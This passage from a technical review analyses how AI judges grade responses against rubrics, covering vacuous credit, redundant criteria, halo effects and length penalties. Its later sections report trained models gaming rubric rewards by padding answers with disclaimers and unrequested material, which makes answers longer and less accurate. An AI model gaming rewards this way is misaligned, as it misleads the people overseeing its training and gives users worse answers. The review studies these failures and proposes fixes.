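Some requirements belong together in one criterion. *Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating and refining rubrics, keeps the longitude and latitude of Tokyo's Imperial Palace in one criterion because neither is much use without the other. A judge that credits the longitude alone still makes a mistake, but splitting the criterion would award points for an answer of little use.

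The judges in these experiments were already told to give the mark only if the response met every part of the criterion. Bundling made the error possible, but the judge also had to disregard that instruction to make it. The instructions made an exception for criteria containing "such as", "for example" or "including", where the response need not cover every example. This makes "including" risky when the writer wants every item covered. If the criterion is "explains the risks, including bleeding and infection", a response could earn the mark under these rules by mentioning only one of the two.

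Removing compound criteria doesn't eliminate the error either. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges on 2,458 human-labelled verdicts about long research reports and records of coding agents at work, after filtering out criteria that were ambiguous or combined several independent conditions. Even so, one of the two main errors they found in leading models was treating partial evidence as full satisfaction. In a simplified version of one case, the criterion clearly required a coding assistant not to quote its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to reveal a secret key but quoted the hidden rule behind the refusal, and the judge wrongly gave the mark because the key was safe.

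The taxonomy doesn't show whether judges grade compound criteria worse than others, because that depends on what share of all the criteria were compound. If a third were, it would be unremarkable for compound criteria to account for 36% of the false credits. Broad wording is probably underrepresented, because a false credit counts only if all three panel judges reject it, and at least one might accept that a response met a criterion like "considers the patient's location".

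### Requiring evidence for each mark

Fan and Yoon's remedy, MetaRubric, has the judge give three scores between 0 and 1 for every criterion. Satisfaction measures whether the response fulfils the requirement correctly, coverage whether the required information or action is there, and support whether the response and the permitted evidence back it up. The criterion's mark is the lowest of the three:

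$$\rho_k = \min(\text{satisfaction}_k,\ \text{coverage}_k,\ \text{support}_k)$$

The remark about regional guidelines might score 0.9 for satisfaction and 0.8 for support, but with a coverage of 0 it earns nothing. Coverage alone isn't enough, since a response can cover a study's sample size but state the wrong number. These marks replace the yes/no marks in the weighted sum. Two further adjustments lower the total if the response makes unsupported claims elsewhere or is irrelevant, incoherent or padded.

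All three scores come from the same judge in the same call, so the cap works only if the judge detects missing content when asked about it directly. MetaRubric therefore adds a check that doesn't use the judge. A small model is given only the response and answers multiple-choice questions about facts the response should contain, such as when a patient should return if symptoms don't improve. MetaRubric multiplies the weighted share of correct answers by 0.3 and adds the result to the reward.

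Between training stages, a model also rewrites ambiguous criteria, using recent responses to find wording that allows vacuous credit. The rewrite may clarify what the original criterion requires but not change it. It takes effect only if it brings the judge's marks closer to reference judgments on 20 held-out cases and passes a separate review of its meaning. By the end of training on HealthBench, 45.2% of the criteria had changed and the average criterion had grown from 40.8 to 46.3 words. One weakness is that GPT-5.4-mini, which kept 69.8% of its awards in the deletion test, was the judge, the rewriter, the reviewer and the source of the reference judgments. A misreading it makes consistently could therefore pass every check.

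MetaRubric adjusts the weights too. It starts with 4 points for a nice-to-have criterion, 5 for a should-have, 6 for a must-have and 8 for a contraindication, meaning something that would be harmful. After each stage, a separate grading pass measures how often the model fails each group of similar criteria, and the weights become

$$w = \omega\, e^{\tau}, \qquad \tau \leftarrow \tau + 0.1\,(L - \bar{L})$$

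where $\omega$ is the starting weight, $\tau$ the group's accumulated adjustment, $L$ the group's failure rate and $\bar{L}$ the average over all groups. If the model fails one group 80% of the time and the average is 50%, that group's weight rises by about 3%. Limits keep every weight between 17% below and 20% above its starting value and preserve the order of importance. The adjustment can't repair loose wording, and could make things worse. If the grading pass also credits absent content, the criterion looks mastered and loses weight.

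Compared with ordinary GRPO, MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of questions about biomedical research, by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points for three different models. On the accuracy score of HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, the gains were 2.5 to 3.2 points. But Dr. GRPO, which changes only how training calculates its updates and does nothing about vacuous credit, produced most of the same gains. MetaRubric beat Dr. GRPO by only 0.4 to 1.8 points on PubMedQA. On HealthBench-Hard, it was ahead by 0.6 and 0.7 points for two models and behind by 0.3 for the third. The experiments used one training run per setting, so differences this small could be due to chance.

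Fan and Yoon also tested the method with parts removed. Without the evidence checks, Qwen3-4B scored 1.2 points lower on HealthBench-Hard, and with the original wording and weights frozen it scored 3.2 points lower. This suggests the revisions contributed more than the checks. Yet when they trained the model from the beginning on the finished rubric, it scored only 9.0, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with the original rubric. They argue that revising the rubric during training helps because the changes respond to the model's errors as they arise. If so, clearer criteria alone would not produce the gain, at least when their weights reflect errors from late in training.

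*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) relies less on the judge's reading. A program runs deterministic checks on the criteria that allow them, and the judge grades the rest with only the context needed. A program check can't count a remark about regions as a question, but someone first has to write a criterion precise enough for a program to check.

### How far a stronger judge helps

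In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of types hardly changed between judges, subjects or stages of training. They read this as a sign that the failures reflect limits of rubric grading in general rather than the blind spots of one model. The explanation may also be simpler. Both judges graded the same rubrics, with the same compound criteria, so the criteria could determine where errors can happen while the judge's ability determines how often they do. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that models could learn to write worse answers when the judge applied the rubric correctly.

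An easier measure is to tell the judge to be strict. On a fifth of their test cases, Peng and colleagues tried instructing judges to credit a criterion only if it was explicitly and completely met. For coding records, this raised the balanced accuracy (the average of a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria) of two weaker judges by 8.5 and 11.8 points. But it lowered the accuracy of Kimi K2.6, one of the stronger judges, by 9.2 points, and on research reports it hurt more often than it helped. Strict instructions may also encourage the other main error they found, the opposite of vacuous credit, in which judges add requirements that aren't in the criterion.

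A judge's accuracy can also depend on how many criteria it marks at once. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that judges were more accurate when they marked one criterion at a time and explained their reasoning. Peng and colleagues found that every judge they tested on the coding records, which averaged 49,000 tokens (word fragments), lost accuracy once it had to mark four or five criteria together. On shorter medical answers, Mahmoud and colleagues found that marking criteria separately changed agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points. Separate marking therefore seems most useful when the evidence is scattered through a long text.

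A judge that agrees more often with a trusted reference isn't always better for training. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with a range of judges and had three leading models score the results. Qwen3-8B scored 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20 as its judge, 0.45 with the much cheaper Gemma 4 26B, and 0.37 with GPT-OSS-20B, although GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the references more closely than Grok did. Very weak judges could still do harm, and one left the smallest model well below its untrained score. One likely reason for the mismatch between agreement and training results is that agreement counts every criterion equally, while GRPO responds to weighted differences among the responses in a group. A judge that makes many errors affecting all the responses alike could do less damage than one whose errors are fewer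 but favor empty answers. The experiment didn't specifically test whether models had learned to exploit their judges.

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes, and the evidence that judges do is mixed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the most confident errors that Jev, a model that returns probabilities without written reasoning, made on seven sets of human ratings. Three language-model judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies did so 95% of the time. But Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading judges coincided only 16% to 21% of the time.

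The criteria may account for some of this difference. Ambiguous criteria could lead every judge to the same wrong answer, and Peng and colleagues had removed them. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that their human raters followed conventions that the criteria never stated. But the studies also differ in other ways. Rao and Callison-Burch selected errors made with high confidence. On most of their rating scales, the judges were also harsher than the human raters, so many of the shared errors were not false credit.

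## Redundant criteria and the extra weight they give one quality

When several criteria reward the same quality, a judge can mark every criterion correctly and still score the worse of two responses higher. Suppose a developer wants accuracy to count for half of the score, and safety and thoroughness for a quarter each. The rubric has one criterion for each quality, with weights of 2, 1 and 1. Response A is accurate and safe but terse, while response B is thorough and safe but wrong. A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.5.

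The developer then decides that "is thorough" is too vague and replaces it with three criteria, each with a weight of 1: "covers the topic fully", "goes into detail" and "leaves out nothing important". B now wins by 0.67 to 0.5, although neither response has changed and the judge has made no mistake.

| Thoroughness criteria | Total weight | Points for A | Points for B | Score of A | Score of B |
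|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 13 | 3 | 11 | 0.23 | 0.85 |

A earns 2 points for accuracy, and B earns 1 point for each thoroughness criterion, so B ties with two such criteria and wins with three or more. If A and B formed a response group in training, standard GRPO would give A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1 under the original rubric. The longer rubric would swap the signs, so training would reinforce the wrong answer.

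Redundant criteria can change the ranking only when the responses differ in the quality that the rubric counts several times. If A were as thorough as B, both would score the same on the extra thoroughness criteria, and A would still win.

The effective weight of a quality is the total weight of all the criteria that reward it:

$$W_q = \sum_{k \in S_q} w_k$$

where $S_q$ is the set of criteria that reward quality $q$. Dividing by the rubric's total weight gives the quality's share of the score. In the example, the share for thoroughness rises from 25% to 50%. Accuracy falls from 50% to 33% and safety from 25% to 17%, even though the developer never touched their criteria or weights.

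It isn't always obvious which criteria reward a quality. A more general way to find the quality's effective weight is to change only that quality in a response and add up the weights of the criteria whose marks change. Making response A thorough would add 1 point out of 4 under the first rubric and 3 out of 6 under the second.

### How criteria come to overlap

The simplest cause of redundancy is paraphrase. "The reasoning is clear" and "the argument is easy to follow" describe the same quality, so almost any response that meets one meets the other. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists redundancy as one of nine ways a rubric can fail. It traces the idea to Gregory Boyle's 1991 work on psychological questionnaires, where rephrased items can make a scale longer without making it measure anything more.

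One criterion can also imply another. In the bicarbonate rubric, any response that shows the steps also applies the formula. Suppose 60% of responses apply the formula and half of those also show the steps. The marks on the two criteria would then have a correlation of 0.53, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always move together. Because the overlap is only partial, the criterion for showing the steps still adds some information.

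Criteria that ask for different things can overlap because they have a shared cause. Shen and colleagues give the example of two blood tests, C-reactive protein and the erythrocyte sedimentation rate. Inflammation raises both, so a doctor shouldn't count two high results as two independent findings. In written answers, the shared cause is often length. A longer answer is more likely to meet separate criteria for including an example, defining its terms and mentioning an exception. None of these criteria paraphrases or implies another, so a developer who compared only their wording would miss the overlap.

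The last cause is the judge. If it gives an impressive response the benefit of the doubt on every criterion, the marks will be correlated even when the criteria measure unrelated qualities.

### The halo effect

Psychologists call this the halo effect, a term that *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces to Edward Thorndike's work in 1920. The paper describes it as the influence of an overall evaluation on judgments of individual attributes, even when there is enough evidence to judge each one separately. It tests a language model for the effect by asking the model to rate one attribute of something, then adding a positive or negative description of an unrelated attribute and checking whether the rating changes.

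In the opening example, a judge impressed by B's thoroughness might wrongly mark its facts as accurate. B would then score 1.0 against A's 0.75, even with the original rubric of three distinct criteria. Changing the weights would not help much, because if the judge gives a response the same mark on every criterion, the weighted average equals that mark whatever the weights are.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that AI judges often conflate distinct qualities such as fluency and relevance. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. The judges compared each model's responses with those of an early version of GPT-4 on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. They marked all five criteria in a single reply and were told not to mix them. The rank correlation,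 averaged over the four judges, still exceeded 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, meaning that criteria with different names behave almost like a single one.

Some of that correlation probably has causes other than halo. The models in that comparison ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A model that writes barely coherent text will do badly on almost any criterion, so even a perfect judge would give correlated marks. The instructions also linked two of the criteria by telling judges that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

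Another result fits poorly with the idea that one overall impression determined both the five marks and the overall verdict each judge also gave. If it had, the marks should have predicted the verdict well. They explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but only about 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning.

Other judges have distinguished between criteria. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares how two AI judges, human experts and crowd workers scored summaries on four criteria. The AI judges separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts did, but grouped them differently. The crowd workers hardly separated them, so their four scores came close to measuring a single quality.

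Researchers measuring halo have to remove the correlation that arises because some responses are better than others. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this for 12 judges that scored 977 Portuguese exam essays on five skills. A statistical model predicted each mark from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the skill. The differences between the actual and predicted marks were then correlated across skills, and halo was the average of those correlations. If a judge scored an essay higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, for example, that pair of marks added to the halo.

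When judges and humans used the same scoring scheme, Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the judges showed more halo. The first comparison had suggested that the judges showed at least as much halo as trained human raters, but it compared marks on the Portuguese essays with human marks on English ones. Some of the remaining correlation may also be real, since a student with a good vocabulary may well write better sentences than their overall ability would predict.

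### Marking criteria separately or together

A judge that grades a whole rubric in one reply can see its earlier verdicts as it writes each new one. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, argues that this inevitably makes the verdicts depend on each other and makes the judge more likely to favor the same response on every criterion. The dependence arises even though the judge is instructed to treat each criterion independently.

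The obvious remedy is to mark each criterion in a separate call. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) make this the default in *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric grading, to reduce halo and confusion between criteria. They base this choice on earlier research, while their own comparisons of settings cover the order of answer options, worked examples and the number of judges. Separate calls can't remove halo entirely, because the judge still reads the whole response each time and can form an impression of it.

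Sunkavalli found that scoring each skill in a separate call halved the halo effect. This is the clearest evidence for scoring skills separately, but the test was an exploratory addition to a study whose plan was fixed in advance, and it used essay scores rather than the yes/no criteria of most training rubrics.

Feuer and colleagues also scored correctness, conciseness and style in separate calls. The scores changed dramatically but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, so they concluded that joint marking had not caused the collapse. The ranking alone doesn't support that conclusion, because the strongest models could stay on top even if separate scoring lowered the correlations between criteria. The comparison doesn't report those correlations.

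Reducing halo doesn't necessarily make marks more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three language models with and without separate marking on nine sets of human ratings, which gave 27 comparisons. In 16, the two methods were within 5 points in accuracy, and 7 were inconclusive. Separate marking was significantly better in two, by 4.5 and 5.3 points, and significantly worse in two, by 5.9 and 6.1. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the two results against separate marking remained clearly significant. Pan and colleagues' finding that separate marking is more accurate therefore doesn't hold for every judge and task.

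Both results against separate marking came from essays by English learners, which the judges graded too harshly. For one judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, joint marking raised accuracy on syntax from 13% to 31% and on vocabulary from 12% to 26%, but lowered it on cohesion from 45% to 33%. This made accuracy more similar across the traits. Joint marking could have this effect by pulling a judge's marks for different traits closer together, but the researchers didn't measure whether it did. A halo can also improve accuracy when the qualities go together, because an overall impression is then a useful clue to each.

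Marking each criterion separately took 4.9 times as many requests in these experiments but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because a judge has to write a verdict on every criterion either way.

### Less evidence than the number of criteria suggests

Redundancy causes a second problem even when the effective weights are right. Each criterion is imperfect evidence of which response is better. Independent errors partly cancel out across criteria, but criteria that share the same errors all favor the wrong response together, so adding more of them does little to correct the result.

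Shen and colleagues put this into a formula. Let $Y$ be +1 if the first of two responses is truly better and −1 if the second is. Each criterion casts a vote $\hat{Y}_k$ on the same scale. On average this vote equals $\mu_k Y$, where $\mu_k$ is the criterion's edge over guessing, and the rest of the vote, $Z_k = \hat{Y}_k - \mu_k Y$, is its error. The probability that the weighted sum of votes picks the wrong response is at most

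$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{2V}\right)$$

where $\Delta = \sum_k w_k \mu_k$ is the combined edge and $V$ is the variance of the combined error $\sum_k w_k Z_k$.

Now suppose there are $m$ criteria, each with weight 1, the same edge $\mu$ and the same error variance $\sigma^2$, and that every pair of errors has the same correlation $\rho$. The combined edge is $m\mu$. The variance has one term for each criterion and one for each ordered pair:

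$$V = m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

Substituting both into the bound gives

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

With no correlation, the last fraction is simply $m$. With correlation, the rubric has the same bound as a smaller number of independent criteria:

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

This is the effective number of criteria. As $m$ grows, it approaches $1/\rho$ but never exceeds it.

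| Number of criteria | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.1 |

Twenty criteria whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more such criteria never raises that figure above 2. Even at a correlation of 0.1, doubling a rubric from ten criteria to twenty adds the equivalent of fewer than two independent criteria.

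The result assumes that every criterion favors the better response more often than not, which rules out saturated criteria because they have no edge. It also assumes that the errors behave roughly like normally distributed noise, which isn't always true when votes are only +1 or −1. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the formula with a single $\rho$ is an idealization, since real criteria differ in their edges and correlations.

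The bound is also loose. A single criterion that picks the better response 70% of the time has an error rate of 30%, but the bound only guarantees a rate below about 91%. The effective number is therefore better for comparing rubrics than for predicting how often a judge will be wrong.

$\rho$ is the correlation between the criteria's errors, not between their marks. Suppose two criteria each pick the better response 90% of the time and err independently. They will agree on 82% of pairs because both are usually right, and their votes will have a correlation of 0.64. If we used 0.64 as $\rho$, we would conclude that twenty such criteria are worth only 1.5 independent ones, when they are worth twenty. For the same reason, Feuer and colleagues' figure of 0.93 doesn't show that their five criteria were worth only 1.1.

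Measuring $\rho$ properly requires knowing which response is actually better, at least for a sample of pairs. Shen and colleagues set their correlation-aware weights using correlations estimated from unlabeled marks, so their estimates can't distinguish shared errors from shared correct marks.

Unequal weights reduce the effective number too. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the judge's errors on the criteria are independent and equally large, the effective number is

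$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

For the bicarbonate rubric, with weights of 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3, this is 400 / 84, or about 4.8 instead of 5.

The same formula shows that adding redundant criteria can reduce the evidence a rubric provides. A rubric with three independent criteria of equal weight has an effective number of 3. Adding two exact copies of one criterion, which repeat all of its errors, is equivalent to giving the original three criteria weights of 3, 1 and 1. The effective number falls to 25 / 11, or about 2.3, because the copied criterion's errors now count three times.

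### Older research on dependence and splitting

Test designers faced the same problem long before AI judges. A student who misunderstands a reading passage may get every question about it wrong. Standard test theory assumes that, once a student's ability is known, the answer to one question provides no further information about the answer to another. Questions about the same passage break this assumption, so a test that treats them as independent seems more precise than it is. Wendy Yen examined this problem, known as local item dependence, in a 1993 paper that Aich and colleagues cite when discussing redundancy. The correlation $\rho$ measures a form of local dependence, the extent to which criteria still agree after allowing for which response is better.

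Decision analysts found that describing an objective in more detail can lead people to give it more weight. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the considerations in a decision with three objectives, which were described using three, four, five or six attributes in all. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. The bias appeared with several weighting methods, though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from people's overall judgments. Weber and colleagues think the extra detail made those objectives more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

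*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes instead that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. Someone who sees accuracy, safety and thoroughness as three items starts by giving each a third of the weight. If thoroughness is split into three items, making five in total, it starts with three fifths, and a small adjustment still leaves it with too much weight.

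The bias describes groups better than individuals. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) show in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that averages over many people can suggest a bias that doesn't describe any one person's behavior. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports an experiment in which splitting an attribute sometimes raised its weight and sometimes lowered it.

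Rubrics can produce the same result without a psychological bias. If whoever writes the rubric gives each criterion a fixed number of points, every new criterion about thoroughness adds its full weight to that quality. Preventing this would require dividing the original weight among the parts. With a weight of 1/3 for each of the three thoroughness criteria, A again beats B by 0.75 to 0.5.

### Telling double counting from deliberate emphasis

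Correlated marks don't prove that a rubric is faulty. Good responses tend to be good in several ways. For example, a model that knows the correct dose of a medicine is more likely to know the reason for it. Separate criteria are still useful for identifying exceptions. Response B in the bicarbonate example gets the arithmetic right and the dose wrong, and a rubric that dropped either criterion because the two usually agree would miss the difference. The correlation may also weaken during training, where a model can learn to produce one quality without the other.

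Developers can also deliberately write several criteria for one quality to make it count more. For a question about chest pain, a developer may want separate criteria for naming the warning signs, telling the user to call an ambulance and telling them not to drive. Together these may carry half of the score, which is reasonable if the emergency advice matters that much. Separate criteria also give partial credit to a response that covers two of the three, and they avoid the problems of a compound criterion.

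Even exact duplicates don't distort the score if the developer wants their combined weight. Three copies with a weight of 1 give the same result as one criterion with a weight of 3, provided that the judge marks the copies consistently. If it doesn't, the copies average out some of its random errors. But Sunkavalli found that repeated grading made scores more stable without making them more accurate, so copies can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

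Overlapping criteria are legitimate emphasis if the rubric's author would have given the same combined weight to a single criterion that replaced them. Otherwise, the rubric is double counting. To decide what to do about the overlap, the author can also ask whether a response could meet one of the criteria and fail another in a way that matters to the user.

| Overlapping criteria | Would the author choose their combined weight? | Can they differ in a way that matters? | Result |
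|---|---|---|---|
| Three on thoroughness, worth 3 points against 2 for accuracy | No, the author intended 1 | Hardly ever | Double counting: merge them |
| Formula and steps of the calculation, worth 8 points against 5 for the dose | Probably not, since the dose affects the patient | Yes, a response can apply the formula without showing the steps | Double counting: keep both and lower their weights |
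| Three on emergency advice, worth half of the score | Yes, if the author wants safety to dominate | Yes, a response can omit the warning about driving | Legitimate emphasis |

The test works best if the author decides how much each quality should count before writing any criteria. Otherwise the author may be tempted to accept whatever total the list produces, much as people in the splitting experiments may have stayed too close to equal weights.

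Shared causes and halo are harder to catch because the criteria look unrelated. The author can edit a response in one respect and see which marks change. If adding a paragraph of general background raises the marks on four criteria, the author can ask whether the paragraph deserves the combined weight of all four. To detect halo, the edit should leave the content relevant to the other criteria unchanged, so that any change in their marks comes from the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch built a similar check into CHARM-100, a set of 100 artificial chatbot conversations that accompanies *Autorubric*. Some of its replies are natural in style but factually wrong, which exposes a judge that relies on its overall impression.

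## What models learn when many criteria reward adding content

Longer answers tend to meet more criteria, so a model in training can easily earn more reward by writing more. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a model learned to do this even when its judge rarely gave credit by mistake, and that judges who didn't see the rubric rated the longer answers worse.

Mahmoud and colleagues divide criteria into two types. A presence-based criterion rewards a response for including something, such as three symptoms of a disease or advice to see a doctor. An absence-based criterion rewards it for avoiding something, such as false medical statements. A language model classified 12,956 criteria from RubricHub rubrics for 500 medical prompts. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%. The imbalance was smaller in HealthBench, at 76.1% and 22.5%. They suggest that the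 imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it could mislead or ramble.

### Comparing answers with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model they had trained with the strong judge to those of the original model. Their reference panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it.

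In the comparison without the rubric, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall. The table gives the average change from the original model to the trained one.

| Quality | Medical prompts | HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
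| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so the reversal comes from what they were asked to judge, not from their ability. But when they judged without the rubric, they had instructions to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That rule is sensible for medical advice, but judges with other instructions might have found a smaller loss.

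A likely reason for the milder HealthBench results in the table is that the model added less text to those answers. They grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, while answers to the other medical prompts grew from 2,086 to 5,778. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder results to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but that can't explain the ratings in the table, because the model had trained on RubricHub's rubrics in both cases and these judges saw no rubric.

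### More claims, so more errors

Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt across several checkpoints, so that differences in difficulty between prompts didn't distort the results. When the model met more presence-based criteria on a prompt, its answer tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), to make more factual claims (0.44) and to contain more false ones (0.20). The share of claims that were false was not correlated with the number of presence-based criteria met (−0.01). Meeting absence-based criteria had essentially no correlation with either length or the number of claims.

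The model therefore seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 20 claims contains two errors and an answer with 50 contains five. The judges' scale for factual correctness is based on the number of errors rather than the share of claims that are false, so the longer answer gets a lower rating.

The model improved most on content that is easy to add. After training, it met 60.4% of criteria for safety disclaimers, up from 25.6%, but only 33.7% of criteria for specific statements, up from 21.1%.

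Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and they trained only one model per setting. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the incentive to pad more directly, by editing an untrained model's medical answers and recording how the reward changes. The reward favored padding even before training. On a scale of 0 to 100, adding substantial unrequested material raised the reward by 22.7 points, and naming a relevant item without discussing it raised it by 7.3. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

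### Where other training runs agree and disagree

Other medical training runs show the same pattern, often more strongly. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training lengthened Qwen3-4B's answers from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. Its score on HealthBench's rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for appropriateness, based on physicians' criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria cover, for example, whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

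Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts with a different judge. Answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, and the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. In one example, the model repeatedly wished the user well, signed off and started answering again.

Longer answers aren't always worse. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, legal and financial answers grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to 4,900 with every training judge, but the researchers could not tell how much of the growth was padding. *SERPO* (2026), which updates its rubrics during training, reports its best scores with answers only about 36% longer. A version without those updates wrote answers 2.3 times as long as the original model's and scored lower.

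Creative and practical writing is the clearest case in which the trained model did not get worse. On those tasks, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a 16-point rise in appropriateness, and judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. The reason is unclear, but added material may be more useful in a story or an essay than in an answer to a worried parent.

In science, the two judges disagreed about which model was better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in about 90% of the pairs where it had a consistent preference. Yet almost none of the answers DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred passed its own check for repetition and unhelpful material. It evidently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the added length.

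Tests with short answers can miss padding. Gunjal and colleagues found that training with rubrics also improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. This suggests that the model's knowledge didn't suffer, but multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure whether its written answers became padded.

### Adding negative criteria

Adding criteria that penalize padding and errors has produced poor results so far. Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 37.2% on HealthBench whether or not its rubrics included negative criteria, and Li and colleagues' model did worse with them. But HealthBench mainly rewards content, so neither result is strong evidence about padding. In a run described in *QUBRIC* (2026), the rubrics already included "must not" criteria, yet answers grew 56% longer, with 114% more hedging, and the share of those criteria that the model met fell by 30 percentage points.

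Ryu and colleagues tested the remedy by adding two general criteria to every rubric, one requiring that every part of the answer be necessary and the other that every claim be correct. In a separate run, they raised the weights of the existing absence-based criteria. The table compares these runs with others that changed the reward itself.

| Reward in training | Rubric coverage | Length in characters | Preferred to the original model |
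|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Standard rubric reward | 35.7% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Absence-based criteria weighted more | 36.4% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| Coverage combined with precision | 32.5% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

One likely reason for the failure is that these criteria are all-or-nothing. Once an answer contains one false claim, it has failed "every claim is correct", and further false claims carry no further penalty. Even in the original model's answers, fewer than half of the sentences were both necessary and correct, so those answers would rarely meet such a criterion. If no response in a group meets the criterion, it cannot affect their advantages.

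A less demanding criterion with a large weight did better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* adds one requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, and gives it between a sixth and a third of the new total weight. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, with no loss of coverage. The training judge had failed 54% of the untrained model's answers on this criterion, so the criterion could distinguish between responses from the start. But it is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria used in the test, and 34.2 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

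### Penalizing length

A length penalty is simpler, and benchmark designers already use one. HealthBench Professional, a version of the benchmark built on clinicians' conversations, adjusts each score for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula as

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

where $s$ is the rubric score, $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters and $c$ is 0.0000294. Every extra 1,000 characters therefore costs 2.9 points out of 100. The penalty would do little against the padding measured above. To cancel the 22.7 points that unrequested material earned, the addition would have to be about 7,700 characters long, more than twice the length of a typical untrained answer. This comparison is rough because the rubrics differ.

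A larger penalty could remove useful content. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system, reports an average rubric score of 0.68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and 0.47 for shorter ones, which tended to omit required details.

Training results are mixed too. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness almost unchanged, at 27.1. Shorter answers can therefore be just as badly focused, but this doesn't show that length is harmless, because the model still wrote more than twice as much as before training.

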